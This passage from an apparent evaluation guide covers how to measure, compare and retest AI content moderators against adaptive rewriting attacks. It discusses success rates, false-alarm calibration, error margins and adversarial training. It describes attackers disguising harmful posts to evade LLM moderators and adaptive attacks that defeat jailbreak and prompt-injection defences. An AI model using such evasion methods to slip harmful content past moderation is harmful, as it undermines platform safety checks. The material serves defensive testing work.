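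The evaluator should then describe the attacker and its limits when stating the claim. For example, the evaluator might report that an attacker with 13 attempts per text and access to the moderator's reasons succeeded on 9% of the texts. The evaluator might add that the moderator missed 4% without rewriting and 7% after 13 attempts without feedback, and that the same attacker succeeded on 85% against the previous version of the moderator.

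## Calculating success rates and comparing moderators

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities, so the rates reported for two moderators often can't be compared. An attacker's success rate of 9% against a new moderator and 85% against the old one is good news only if both figures measure the same thing.

### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a particular kind of attacker will succeed on a text from a particular population. Two success rates are worth comparing only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable and each estimate is reasonably accurate. As a medical analogy, they note that a new treatment isn't shown to be better if more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one.

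For two moderators, the evaluator has to match:

- **The texts.** Both tests should start from the same seed texts, or from random samples of the same population.
- **The attacker.** The models, starting strategy, knowledge and feedback should be the same.
- **The budget.** Both attackers should get the same number of attempts at each text.
- **The success criterion.** Both tests need the same policy and the same standard for surviving harm, with the judge's errors measured separately for each moderator.
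- **The way of combining attempts.** A text that got through once in 13 attempts should count the same way in both tests.

The rewrites will differ between moderators because the attacker adapts to each one. Even an identical procedure can give an unfair comparison if one developer trained its moderator on the published seed texts.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. They also measure success in two ways. The automated search's rate of more than 90% against PromptGuard is the share of goals it achieved, while the public contest's rate of 1.0% to 23.8%, depending on the model behind the detector, is the share of submissions that succeeded. The gap between these rates therefore does not show that the search was the better attacker.

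Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar weakness. EvoHarmBench's average success rate is 91.7% for pornography and 62.5% for abuse, but the two categories have different posts, moderator instructions and scoring guides. The pornographic posts may be easier to disguise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that category rates are comparable if the texts in each category are a fair sample of what users submit, but EvoHarmBench's texts aren't.

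The mix of categories also affects the overall ranking. Jian and colleagues gave each category about a fifth of the posts, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied, missing 73.1% and 73.0%. If the gambling and fraud category had made up half the posts, with the other four sharing the rest equally, GPT-5.5 would have missed about 83% and Gemini about 73%. An operator should therefore weight the category results by how common each category is on its own platform.

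### Any attempt or one strategy

Suppose an attacker tries three strategies on a cluster of 20 texts against each of two moderators. The table shows which texts pass moderation and are still harmful.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | At least one strategy works | Best single strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | Texts 1–8 | Texts 7–14 | Texts 11–16 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
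| Moderator B | Texts 1–6 | Texts 1–10 | Texts 3–10 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Moderator A is worse against a user who will try anything to get one post published, because 16 of the 20 texts eventually get through, but it is better against a spammer who needs one trick that works on a whole batch. Publishing only one of the two measures would mislead operators who face the other kind of attacker.

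Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used "Top-1" for both measures. In their classification, EvoHarmBench's figure is closest to "Best 1 (in-sample, universal)" because it scores one strategy for a whole group of texts, on the same texts used to develop it. Both measures tend to rise with the number of strategies tried, so a result after 12 revisions is not comparable with one after 50.

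The evaluator also has to choose between averaging over texts and averaging over clusters. If a strategy succeeds on all 5 texts in one cluster and 10 of 25 in another, its success rate is 50% averaged over texts and 70% averaged over clusters. EvoHarmBench averages over clusters for its category figures and over texts for its overall figures.

For each of the seven leading moderators, the average of the five category figures is 0.3 to 1.1 points above the overall figure. The categories are equal in size, so the difference must come from smaller clusters having higher success rates, as one would expect if a strategy is easier to fit to five texts than to 25.

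### Why the comparison needs harmless posts

A moderator that blocks everything, including harmless text, has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that EvoHarmBench does not measure false alarms and is not a balanced test of moderation quality.

This omission matters because the instructions for all five categories lean towards passing doubtful posts, and one model may follow them more closely than another. The gap between GLM 5.1's 88.8% and GPT-5.5's 73.1% could therefore reflect a difference in caution as well as ability.

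The results for small models are ambiguous in the same way. Jian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 labelled platform posts, half of them harmful, and the attacker's success rate on pornography fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The model may have learned to recognise disguised pornography or just to block more posts, and only a test on harmless posts could distinguish the two.

Small changes in the false-alarm rate affect many people. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, 990,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the moderator wrongly blocks 9,900 posts. At 5%, it wrongly blocks 49,500, or 39,600 more. If the stricter setting raises the share of harmful posts caught from 60% to 80%, the platform catches 2,000 more of them and wrongly blocks about 20 more harmless posts for each.

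### Matching the false-alarm rates

To compare two moderators fairly, the evaluator can set both to the same false-alarm rate before the attack starts:

1. Collect harmless posts from the platform and divide them at random into two sets.
2. Adjust each moderator's threshold on the first set until it blocks, for example, 1% of the posts.
3. Measure the false-alarm rate again on the second set, and use that figure in the report.
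4. Run the full attack against each moderator at this setting.
5. Repeat the test at a second rate, such as 5%.

The attacker has to start over for the second success rate. Rewrites developed against a lenient threshold may fail against a stricter one even when a new attack would succeed, so reusing them could make the stricter threshold look more effective than it is.

Exact matching requires a score that the evaluator can adjust in small steps. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guardrail models, uses plain verdicts because many commercial services, including Azure Content Safety, return only those. *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability that a language model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its verdict.

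That method may not work if the model explains its reasoning first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning model's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. Moderators in EvoHarmBench also give a reason before their verdict, so they might have the same problem.

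*ConformalGuard* (2026) shows how coarse scores affect a comparison. The table gives the share of positive cases that each of three classifiers caught, with its actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Target false-alarm rate | BERT | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.0%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 99.5% (0.6%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (5.2%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 88.7% (1.5%) |
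| 10% | 100.0% (9.7%) | 97.0% (6.0%) | 95.3% (6.7%) |

At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude appears far better than GPT-4o, but it also raises about eight times as many false alarms. At a target of 5%, GPT-4o is slightly better, but it raises about twice as many false alarms as Claude. The ranking reverses because neither model can get close to the target rate.

If only one moderator has a finely adjustable score, the evaluator should adjust that moderator to a rate the other can reach. For example, BERT could run at Claude's rate of 0.8%. If both moderators return only verdicts, the evaluator can try stricter and more lenient policy wordings for each and pick the pair of wordings with the closest rates. If the rates still differ, the evaluator can rank the moderators only when one both misses fewer harmful posts and blocks fewer harmless ones.

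### Ordinary and unusual harmless posts

A threshold that works on one set of harmless texts can fail on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents on replies from two models, Luna and Sol. The researchers set thresholds that gave no false alarms on 192 calibration texts for either model. On 192 new harmless texts per model, those thresholds flagged 15 of Luna's replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). The new texts used different request templates and source formats, and we can't tell from the experiment which change caused the increase. Chance is unlikely to explain it, since zero alarms in 192 texts would normally mean a true rate below about 2%.

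In a moderation test, the harmless texts should include both ordinary posts and posts with unusual wording. A random sample of ordinary posts gives the false-alarm rate that most users will experience, and the evaluator should match moderators on this rate before comparing them. With 5,000 ordinary posts, the margin of error on a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.3 percentage points.

Testers can use the exceptions in a moderator's instructions to decide what to put in the second set. EvoHarmBench's instructions, for example, exempt fraud warnings, medical education, ordinary complaints and short colloquial replies. The set should also include harmless posts with slang, dialect, jokes or misspellings.

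The evaluator should also have the rewriting model disguise some harmless posts, using the same strategies it used on the harmful ones. Jian and colleagues say their benchmark tests whether a moderator detects the harm in a rewrite rather than the rewriting itself. But if every rewrite is harmful, a moderator can score well by blocking anything that looks odd. A moderator that blocks 60% of harmful rewrites and 55% of harmless ones barely distinguishes between the two.

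Both false-alarm rates need rechecking whenever the model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps a guardrail's threshold fixed while the underlying model is updated, and counts the guardrail as damaged if false alarms at least double or fall by at least half. The same limits would be sensible for flagging changes in a hosted moderator, which its provider might update during a long test.

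### How uncertain is 80.3%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions, so the margin of error shows how far the result might move with a different sample. If EvoHarmBench's 5,002 texts were independent, the earlier formula for held-out texts would give a 95% margin of about 1.1 points on its 80.3% average, or a range of 79.2% to 81.4%.

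But texts in the same cluster share a strategy, so their outcomes are probably correlated. The formula accounts for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of texts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If ρ is 0.3 and the 229 clusters are equal in size, the design effect is about 7.3. The 5,002 texts then carry as much information as about 690 independent ones, and the margin is 3.0 points.

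The 229 clusters are not independent either, since they come from only 47 base groups. The base group is the safer unit for clustering because a new sample of posts would bring in new patterns of evasion. With 47 equal groups and the same ρ, the design effect is about 33, so the 5,002 texts give about as much information as 150 independent texts, and the margin of error is 6.3 percentage points.

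| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Margin with 229 clusters | Margin with 47 base groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| 0.1 | ±1.9 points | ±3.7 points |
| 0.3 | ±3.0 points | ±6.3 points |
| 0.5 | ±3.7 points | ±8.1 points |

The assumed correlation of 0.3 seems reasonable given Miller's figures for other tests. Grouping multiplied the margin by 3.05 on a reading test called DROP, by 1.88 on maths questions translated into several languages, and by 1.10 on another reading test. If the groups in each test were equal in size, these figures imply correlations of about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09.

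The base groups differ greatly in size, with an average of 334 posts for abuse and 53 for pornography. Allowing for this alone raises the margin from 6.3 points to about 7.5. Two other factors would lower it. ρ is probably lower within a base group than within a cluster, because each cluster has its own strategy, and the 80.3% is an average over seven moderators, which smooths out some of the variation between texts. With results for each cluster, Jian and colleagues could calculate the margin directly instead of assuming a correlation.

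Results for single categories are much less certain. Abuse has only three base groups, so a margin of error calculated from the differences between them would be 4.3 times the standard error instead of 1.96 times. Three patterns of abuse also can't be assumed to represent abuse in general, whatever formula is used.

Evaluators often neglect these issues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and an evaluator could resample whole base groups in the same way. None of these margins of error accounts for the judge's errors or the bias from scoring a strategy on the texts used to develop it.

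### Comparing moderators on the same clusters

When two moderators are tested on the same clusters, the evaluator should analyse the difference in their miss rates within each cluster. Suppose moderator A misses 90%, 60% and 30% of the texts in three clusters, and moderator B misses 80%, 50% and 20%. Each moderator's average is very uncertain because the clusters vary so much. But A misses 10 percentage points more in every cluster, which is good evidence that B is better on clusters of this kind.

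Miller gives the standard error for a comparison of this kind. For each text *i*, let *d* be A's result minus B's, with 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and let *d̄* be the average of *d* over all *n* texts. Within each group, add up *d* − *d̄* for all its texts and call the total *D*. Then

standard error of the difference = (1/*n*) · √( Σ *D*² ),

where the sum runs over the groups. If A does worse than B by a similar amount everywhere, the totals are small and so is the standard error.

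In EvoHarmBench, the attacker's success rate was 73.1% against GPT-5.5 and 82.8% against Qwen 3.6 Plus, a difference of 9.7 points. With 47 equal groups and ρ = 0.3, the margin on that difference is about 9.2 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing, so the difference barely exceeds it. If the two moderators' results have a correlation of 0.5 across groups, the paired margin is about 6.6 points, and Qwen would be clearly weaker.

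Jian and colleagues call Gemini 3.1 Pro the strongest moderator in their main evaluation, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is about five texts out of 5,002, which is smaller than any plausible margin of error. Miller criticises the practice of bolding the best score without testing whether its lead could be due to chance, and EvoHarmBench's main table does this.

Before the test, an evaluator can estimate how many groups are needed to detect a given difference between two moderators. If the difference varies from group to group with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test with 47 groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points as reliably would take about 125 groups. Adding more texts from the same groups would help much less than adding groups.

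Seven moderators make 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 pairs with no real difference will appear to differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to several models at once, so the evaluator can first test whether any of them differ. *evalci* (2026) provides free software for paired and grouped comparisons.

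### What repeat runs leave out

Across EvoHarmBench's three repeat runs against small open models, the standard deviations were 0.5 to 0.8 points. Jian and colleagues used the same 20 clusters (four from each category), starting strategies and attacker model each time, so these figures reflect only random variation in the rewrites. They don't show how much the average would change with other clusters or another attacker model. In one of the paper's other experiments, changing the attacker model made a difference of 33 points.

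The choice of clusters seems to matter too. DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 82.3% over the three runs, but 90.6% on the full benchmark. This 8.3-point gap is about ten times the standard deviation between runs. The 20 clusters may have been harder to disguise from this model, since a random set of 20 would have a margin of about 7 points if ρ is 0.3.

In a fuller repeat test, the evaluator would draw a new set of clusters for each run, use at least two attacker models, and include some of the commercial moderators. The report should give the variation from each source separately. Otherwise, readers may mistake a small variation between rewrites for the uncertainty in the overall result.

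### When the published tables disagree

EvoHarmBench reports an average of 91.7% for pornography but lists only 88.0% for that category's most vulnerable cluster. These figures conflict, because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it. Six of the ten most vulnerable clusters listed are pornography clusters, and the lowest value among the ten is 85.7%, so none of the category's other 48 clusters can be above that. The highest possible average for the category is therefore 85.8%, almost six points below the published figure. The figures for gambling and fraud conflict in the same way, with a published average of 89.8% and a highest cluster value of 85.7%.

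As described, the two tables do not match. The main table's averages follow correctly from its own rows, and including the six small models would not remove the mismatch, because their averages for the two categories are even higher. The list may come from different runs. Jian and colleagues evidently ran the attack on at least one moderator outside the main experiment, since they illustrate it with rewrites aimed at GPT-5.4-nano.

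If the list is right and the category averages are wrong, the overall 80.3% would fall by at least about two points. The main finding would still hold, but the count of 139 clusters above 80% and any ranking of clusters would be in doubt. A file with each cluster's result for each moderator would show which figures are right, and evaluators should routinely publish one.

### A reporting template

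The first part of the report describes the test.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Moderator | Exact version, full prompt, threshold and test dates |
| Policy | The rules that define a harmful text |
| Texts | Source, number of seed texts, clusters and base groups, and how many held-out texts |
| Attacker | Models, starting strategy, knowledge and feedback |
| Budget | Attempts per text and total queries |
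| Success | How people checked the surviving harm, and the judge's error rates for each moderator |
| Combining attempts | Best single strategy or any attempt, averaged over texts or clusters |
| Failures | Share of refusals, errors and unusable rewrites |
| Uncertainty | Unit of grouping, method and number of repeat runs |

The second part gives the results at a stated false-alarm rate and is repeated for each rate tested. The figures here are invented. Unless labeled otherwise, a row gives the success rate of the best single strategy found so far for each cluster.

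| Target false-alarm rate: 1% | Moderator A | Moderator B | A minus B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless posts blocked | 1.0% | 0.9% | +0.1 (−0.3 to +0.5) |
| Unusual harmless posts blocked | 7.5% | 2.5% | +5.0 (+3 to +7) |
| Harmful posts missed without rewriting | 22% | 26% | −4 (−9 to +1) |
| Success after 1 attempt | 31% | 38% | −7 (−13 to −1) |
| Success after 5 attempts | 40% | 55% | −15 (−22 to −8) |
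| Success after 13 attempts | 44% | 63% | −19 (−27 to −11) |
| Success after 13 attempts without feedback | 38% | 50% | −12 (−19 to −5) |
| Success on held-out texts | 41% | 57% | −16 (−25 to −7) |
| Texts that got through on any of 13 attempts | 68% | 79% | −11 (−18 to −4) |
| Success in the median cluster | 42% | 66% | −24 (−34 to −14) |
| Clusters with success above 80% | 9 of 100 | 32 of 100 | −23 (−33 to −13) |

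## Repairing a moderator and testing it again

Suppose a test shows that a moderator misses 85% of the rewrites in one cluster of gambling adverts. The operator now knows where the problem is but not how to fix it. The policy may be badly worded, the threshold may be too high, the training data may be too narrow, or the posts may be too difficult to leave to software.

### Finding the fault

The evaluator should start with clusters that have a high success rate and posts that are common or especially harmful on the platform. Reviewers then read a sample of the rewrites that got through, along with the moderator's policy and its reasons. The invented counts below are for 40 such rewrites.

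| What the reviewers find | Rewrites | Probable fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy allows the post | 4 | Policy wording | Rewrite the rule |
| The moderator notices the hidden meaning but considers the evidence insufficient | 9 | Policy wording or threshold | Define sufficient evidence, or lower the threshold |
| The moderator takes the disguise at face value | 22 | Training data or model | Add training examples, or use a more capable model |
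| Trained reviewers disagree about the post | 5 | Too difficult for software alone | Send similar posts to people |

New wording or a lower threshold could catch at most 13 of these 40. The moderator's reasons are useful clues, but a language model's explanation may not match what produced its verdict. A quick check is to reword the policy and resubmit the nine rewrites for which the moderator called the evidence "insufficient". This experiment would also be sensible on EvoHarmBench because its instructions are lenient.

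If the moderator returns scores, the evaluator can compare the scores of the missed rewrites with those of harmless posts. Lowering the threshold will help if the missed rewrites score around 0.4 and few harmless posts score that high. If the rewrites score 0.05, like most harmless posts, any threshold low enough to catch them would also block a large share of harmless posts.

A threshold that works well overall can still do badly on one subject. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors and set each threshold to maximise the detector's overall score. In the category for gay people, the detector Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but also flagged 508 harmless ones. Becker and colleagues blame their thresholds, because the original study's results don't show this problem. That explanation is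 doubtful for Perspective, because its threshold stayed fairly close to the original. Whatever the cause, an operator should break down false alarms by subject after any repair.

Human review helps only with posts that reach the reviewers, and a rewrite that passes with a score of 0.05 never will. Review also takes a lot of labour. If a moderator refers 0.5% of a million daily posts, people have to make 5,000 decisions a day. At the pace of the annotators Jian and colleagues hired, that would take 50 people. Those annotators also wrote out each post's meaning, so reviewers who gave only verdicts would be faster.

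The operator should test one change at a time. If the operator introduces new wording and new training data together and the miss rate falls by 20 points, nobody can tell which change helped, or whether one of them made things worse. When a problem is too urgent for this, the operator can deploy several repairs at once and later remove them one by one in tests on a sample of clusters.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary posts

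Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models, including Qwen3-4B, on the same 5,000 platform posts, then ran the full attack on the original and fine-tuned versions. The table gives ASR@Readable before and after training.

| Category | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 98.6% → 79.0% | 98.6% → 89.9% | 97.7% → 96.4% |
| Abuse | 98.3% → 94.4% | 93.2% → 92.5% | 96.8% → 97.0% |
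| Spam | 83.6% → 85.2% | 85.0% → 86.7% | 72.3% → 84.4% |
| Gambling and fraud | 99.7% → 99.9% | 99.5% → 99.8% | 99.3% → 99.9% |
| Traffic diversion | 83.5% → 86.9% | 81.7% → 88.3% | 88.6% → 86.9% |
| All posts | 92.2% → 89.1% | 91.2% → 91.4% | 90.6% → 92.5% |

None of the three overall changes is clearly larger than chance could produce. The margin of error on each is about 4 points, assuming 47 equal groups, ρ = 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results. Qwen3-4B's 19.6-point improvement on pornography is too large to dismiss as chance. DeepSeek's 12.1-point deterioration on spam is less certain, because the spam posts come from only six base groups.

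Jian and colleagues conclude that training on static moderation data does little for robustness against adaptive rewriting. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, partly because attackers' success rates were already so high before the repair. On gambling and fraud, the rate started above 99%, so it could hardly rise, and it would fall only if the repaired moderator blocked more attacks through all twelve rounds. Suppose an attacker reached 99% by round 2 before the repair and by round 11 after it. The repaired moderator would be much better against someone with three attempts, but the final figures would be identical.

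The researchers exclude the small models from their comparisons of categories and clusters because the success rates are too close to the maximum. The same objection applies to comparing the models before and after training. Publishing the success rate for each round would largely solve this problem.

It is also unclear whether the training improved detection even of the original posts, since the fine-tuned models were not audited directly. There may also have been a mismatch between training and testing. In training, the models answered yes or no to a general question about risk, while the benchmark has them judge one category and give a reason followed by a 0 or 1.

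The experiment also leaves out adversarial training, in which a developer trains the moderator on correctly labeled texts that an attacker has rewritten to fool a classifier. An adaptive test makes this repair possible because it produces such texts, but the experiment's 5,000 posts came from ordinary moderation, not from the rewriting loop.

### Training on rewrites

The published gains from adversarial training are much larger. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automated attacks that altered characters or replaced words against three toxicity classifiers of their own. They filtered about 937,000 rewrites down to 265,000 by removing duplicates, ungrammatical or unnatural text, and rewrites that were no longer toxic. They then added 198,000 of these to 1.48 million ordinary Wikipedia comments, retrained two classifiers, and tested them on 38,539 other harmful rewrites.

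The table shows the results for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

| Training data | DistilBERT: harmful rewrites missed | DistilBERT: harmless rewrites blocked | detoxify: harmful rewrites missed | detoxify: harmless rewrites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Plus harmful rewrites | 14.6% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
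| Plus harmful and harmless rewrites in balance | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on harmful rewrites cut misses by four fifths for DistilBERT and by more than half for detoxify. It also made both classifiers block many more harmless rewrites, probably because they had learned to treat signs of rewriting as signs of toxicity. Adding harmless rewrites to the training data reversed most of this increase and raised misses only slightly. Zhu and colleagues had only 1,510 harmless rewrites of Wikipedia comments for training, so they repeated each one about 130 times to balance them with the harmful ones.

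The false-alarm rates for detoxify, 23.02% and 3.97%, seem to be based on only 126 texts. According to the paper, they come from the Wikipedia test set, which has 1,575 harmless rewrites, but no whole number of false alarms out of 1,575 gives either rate. The rates do match 29 and 5 false alarms out of 126, the number of harmless rewrites in a smaller test set made from tweets.

Zhu and colleagues describe the retrained classifiers as more robust to unseen attacks. The test texts were new, but the paper doesn't mention holding back any attack method for the test. The researchers also didn't attack the retrained classifiers, so the retest shows only that the classifiers learned to recognise text produced by known attacks.

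Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, let the attacker adapt during training. A language model turned real news articles into fake ones by changing facts, and a detector tried to tell them apart. In each of five rounds, the detector trained on 500 new fakes and 500 real articles. The attacker received written criticism of the fakes that the detector had caught, plus an example of an earlier success. For comparison, the researchers trained other detectors on the same number of fakes from an attacker that didn't adapt.

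They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random real article as more credible than a random fake. Guessing scores 50%. When the detector had related news articles available, training against the adaptive attacker produced scores of 74% to 76% across three attacker models, compared with 68% to 71% for the fixed attacker. On fakes written by GPT-5.3 Instant, which played no part in the training, the scores were 69% to 70% for the adaptive attacker and 63% to 67% for the fixed one.

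Adaptation may not explain the whole gain. The adaptive attacker could also consult real articles as a guide to style, and Ma and colleagues don't say whether the fixed attacker could. When they removed the articles, the average score fell to 69.8%, almost exactly the fixed attacker's 69.9%. Better evidence for adaptation comes from another experiment, in which removing only the attacker's written criticism and examples lowered the detector's score by 2.6 to 7.7 points. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be luck.

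Both RADAR retests used fixed sets of fakes. In one of them, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the fakes without feedback from the final detectors. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a retest with a fresh attack, though on film reviews. The researchers retrained a detector of tampered texts on the attack's output, then ran the attack again on 500 new texts. Retraining raised the detector's score under attack by only 5 to 9 points, from a range of 2.8 to 11.0 to a range of 11.6 to 16.4, depending on the classifier it was protecting.

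### Fixed collections and attacks made during training

Nasr and colleagues found even less protection in three language-model defences that developers had trained on known attacks. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% once the attacker adapted. The adaptive attacker also succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection.

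The weakness lies in what training on a fixed collection asks a model to do. Write *L*(θ, *x*) for the training penalty on a harmful text *x*, where θ stands for the moderator's adjustable numbers and the penalty is high if the moderator is likely to pass the text. With a fixed collection of rewrites *x*₁′, *x*₂′ and so on, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

Σ *L*(θ, *xᵢ*′).

If the attacker works inside the training loop, the developer instead tries to minimise

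Σ [max over *y* in *R*(*xᵢ*) of *L*(θ, *y*)],

where *R*(*xᵢ*) is again the set of rewordings that keep the harm. The most damaging rewording changes whenever θ changes, so the developer has to attack the moderator again after each update. No attacker can search every rewording, so in practice training uses the worst ones it can find. Either method also needs a penalty for blocking harmless texts.

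Nasr and colleagues say that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only when trained on attacks optimised during the training itself, and only against the kinds of attack used. A moderator trained against altered spellings may therefore still miss harmful text that is phrased indirectly.

The annotators in *Learning from the Worst* did something similar by hand, and their success rate roughly halved over four rounds of retraining. This is better evidence that repeated repairs can help a hate-speech classifier than a retest on a fixed set of texts would be.

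### Four checks after a repair

The evaluator should run four checks on both the old and the repaired moderator:

- Submit the rewrites that the attacker produced before the repair. This is a regression test, which checks that known failures stay fixed.
- Run a fresh attack, with the same budget, against each moderator.
- Run the fresh attack on held-out clusters that played no part in the repair.
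- Measure false alarms on ordinary, unusual and rewritten harmless posts, with the rates on ordinary posts matched before the attacks.

Testers have to rerun the regression test on the old moderator because its verdicts may not be stable. If its verdicts on about 5% of texts change from one day to the next, about 5% of its old misses will appear fixed without any repair.

The choice of texts can have a similar effect. HateBench selected 120 texts for its attacks using a threshold of 0.055 for OpenAI's moderation model, but judged success at 0.37. Six texts therefore counted as successful attacks on that model before they were rewritten. When Becker and colleagues drew 120 new texts with consistent thresholds, attack success fell by an average of 6.2 points. An operator who changed the texts between tests could easily mistake a difference of that size for a successful repair.

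The evaluator should run the new attack twice, once from the usual starting strategy and once from the strategy that beat the old moderator, since real spammers remember what worked. The evaluator should report both results and judge the repair by the higher attack success rate.

The next table gives an invented example. An operator has 1,200 rewrites from 60 clusters, adds 600 of them to the moderator's training data, and keeps the other 600 for the regression test. The operator leaves another 40 clusters out of the repair entirely. The operator also leaves the threshold unchanged at first, to show the side effects of training.

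| Check | Old moderator | Repaired moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Old rewrites used in training, missed | 63% | 3% |
| Old rewrites kept out of training, missed | 63% | 9% |
| Fresh attack on the same 60 clusters | 63% | 58% |
| Fresh attack on the 40 other clusters | 61% | 60% |
| Ordinary harmless posts blocked | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmless rewrites blocked | 12% | 31% |

The repaired moderator catches most of the old disguises, but the attacker has found others. In the regression test, misses fell from 63% to 9% on old rewrites that the moderator hadn't trained on. The fresh attack still succeeds on 58% of the texts in the same clusters. That 5-point improvement could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points with 20 texts per cluster and the correlations assumed earlier. The rise in blocked harmless rewrites suggests that the moderator now treats the old disguises themselves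 as evidence of harm.

The repair could still be worth having until new disguises spread. If four fifths of evasive posts copy the old disguises and the rest come from attackers who adapt, the overall miss rate falls from 63% to about 19%. However, the repair also causes the platform to wrongly block about 4,000 more of every 990,000 harmless posts. Before releasing it, the operator should raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate on ordinary posts is back to 1.0%, then repeat all the attacks. At that setting, even the small gain against the fresh attack may disappear.

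If the operator uses failures in the 40 other clusters to plan the next repair, the next retest needs new held-out clusters.

### When to test again

A regression test and a false-alarm check don't need an attacker, so an operator can run both after every change to the moderator's prompt, threshold or training. After switching to a new model or doing a new round of training, the operator should also run a new attack. After a small edit to the prompt, it is reasonable to attack a sample of clusters first, then run a full attack if the result changes.

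Operators of a hosted moderator may have to retest when the provider withdraws a version. By the time Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench attacks, OpenAI had deprecated the model used in the original study, so they attacked its successor, omni-moderation, and found it slightly more robust. They ran their tests on a specific dated version, which is good practice. An operator who learns that a version will be withdrawn should attack the old and new versions side by side while both are available.

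If the policy changes, reviewers need to check the labels before anyone runs the tests. Old rewrites that the new policy allows should be removed from the regression test, and newly forbidden posts need their own clusters. Otherwise, a moderator that follows the new policy correctly may appear to have got worse.

An unchanged moderator can also become easier to beat as better attacker models become available. When a capable new model comes out, the evaluator can run it on perhaps 40 clusters alongside the previous attacker. Attacker models can also become less useful. In the original HateBench study, GPT-4 produced 312 hateful texts. When Becker and colleagues repeated the procedure, it produced none, apparently because the two jailbreaks no longer worked. If an attacker model refuses more often in the second of two tests, the success rate will fall and an ineffective repair will seem to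 have worked. Running the same attacker against the old moderator on the same day as the repaired one would reveal this.

User reports can show when new evasive wording appears. Each week, the operator can check newly reported posts for groups that don't fit any existing cluster. Based on EvoHarmBench's clustering settings, the operator could start by requiring eight similar posts to form a new cluster, though a single report may be enough for threats or targeted abuse. The operator then runs a fresh attack using the new cluster. A random sample of posts that passed moderation can catch some of the wording that nobody reports.
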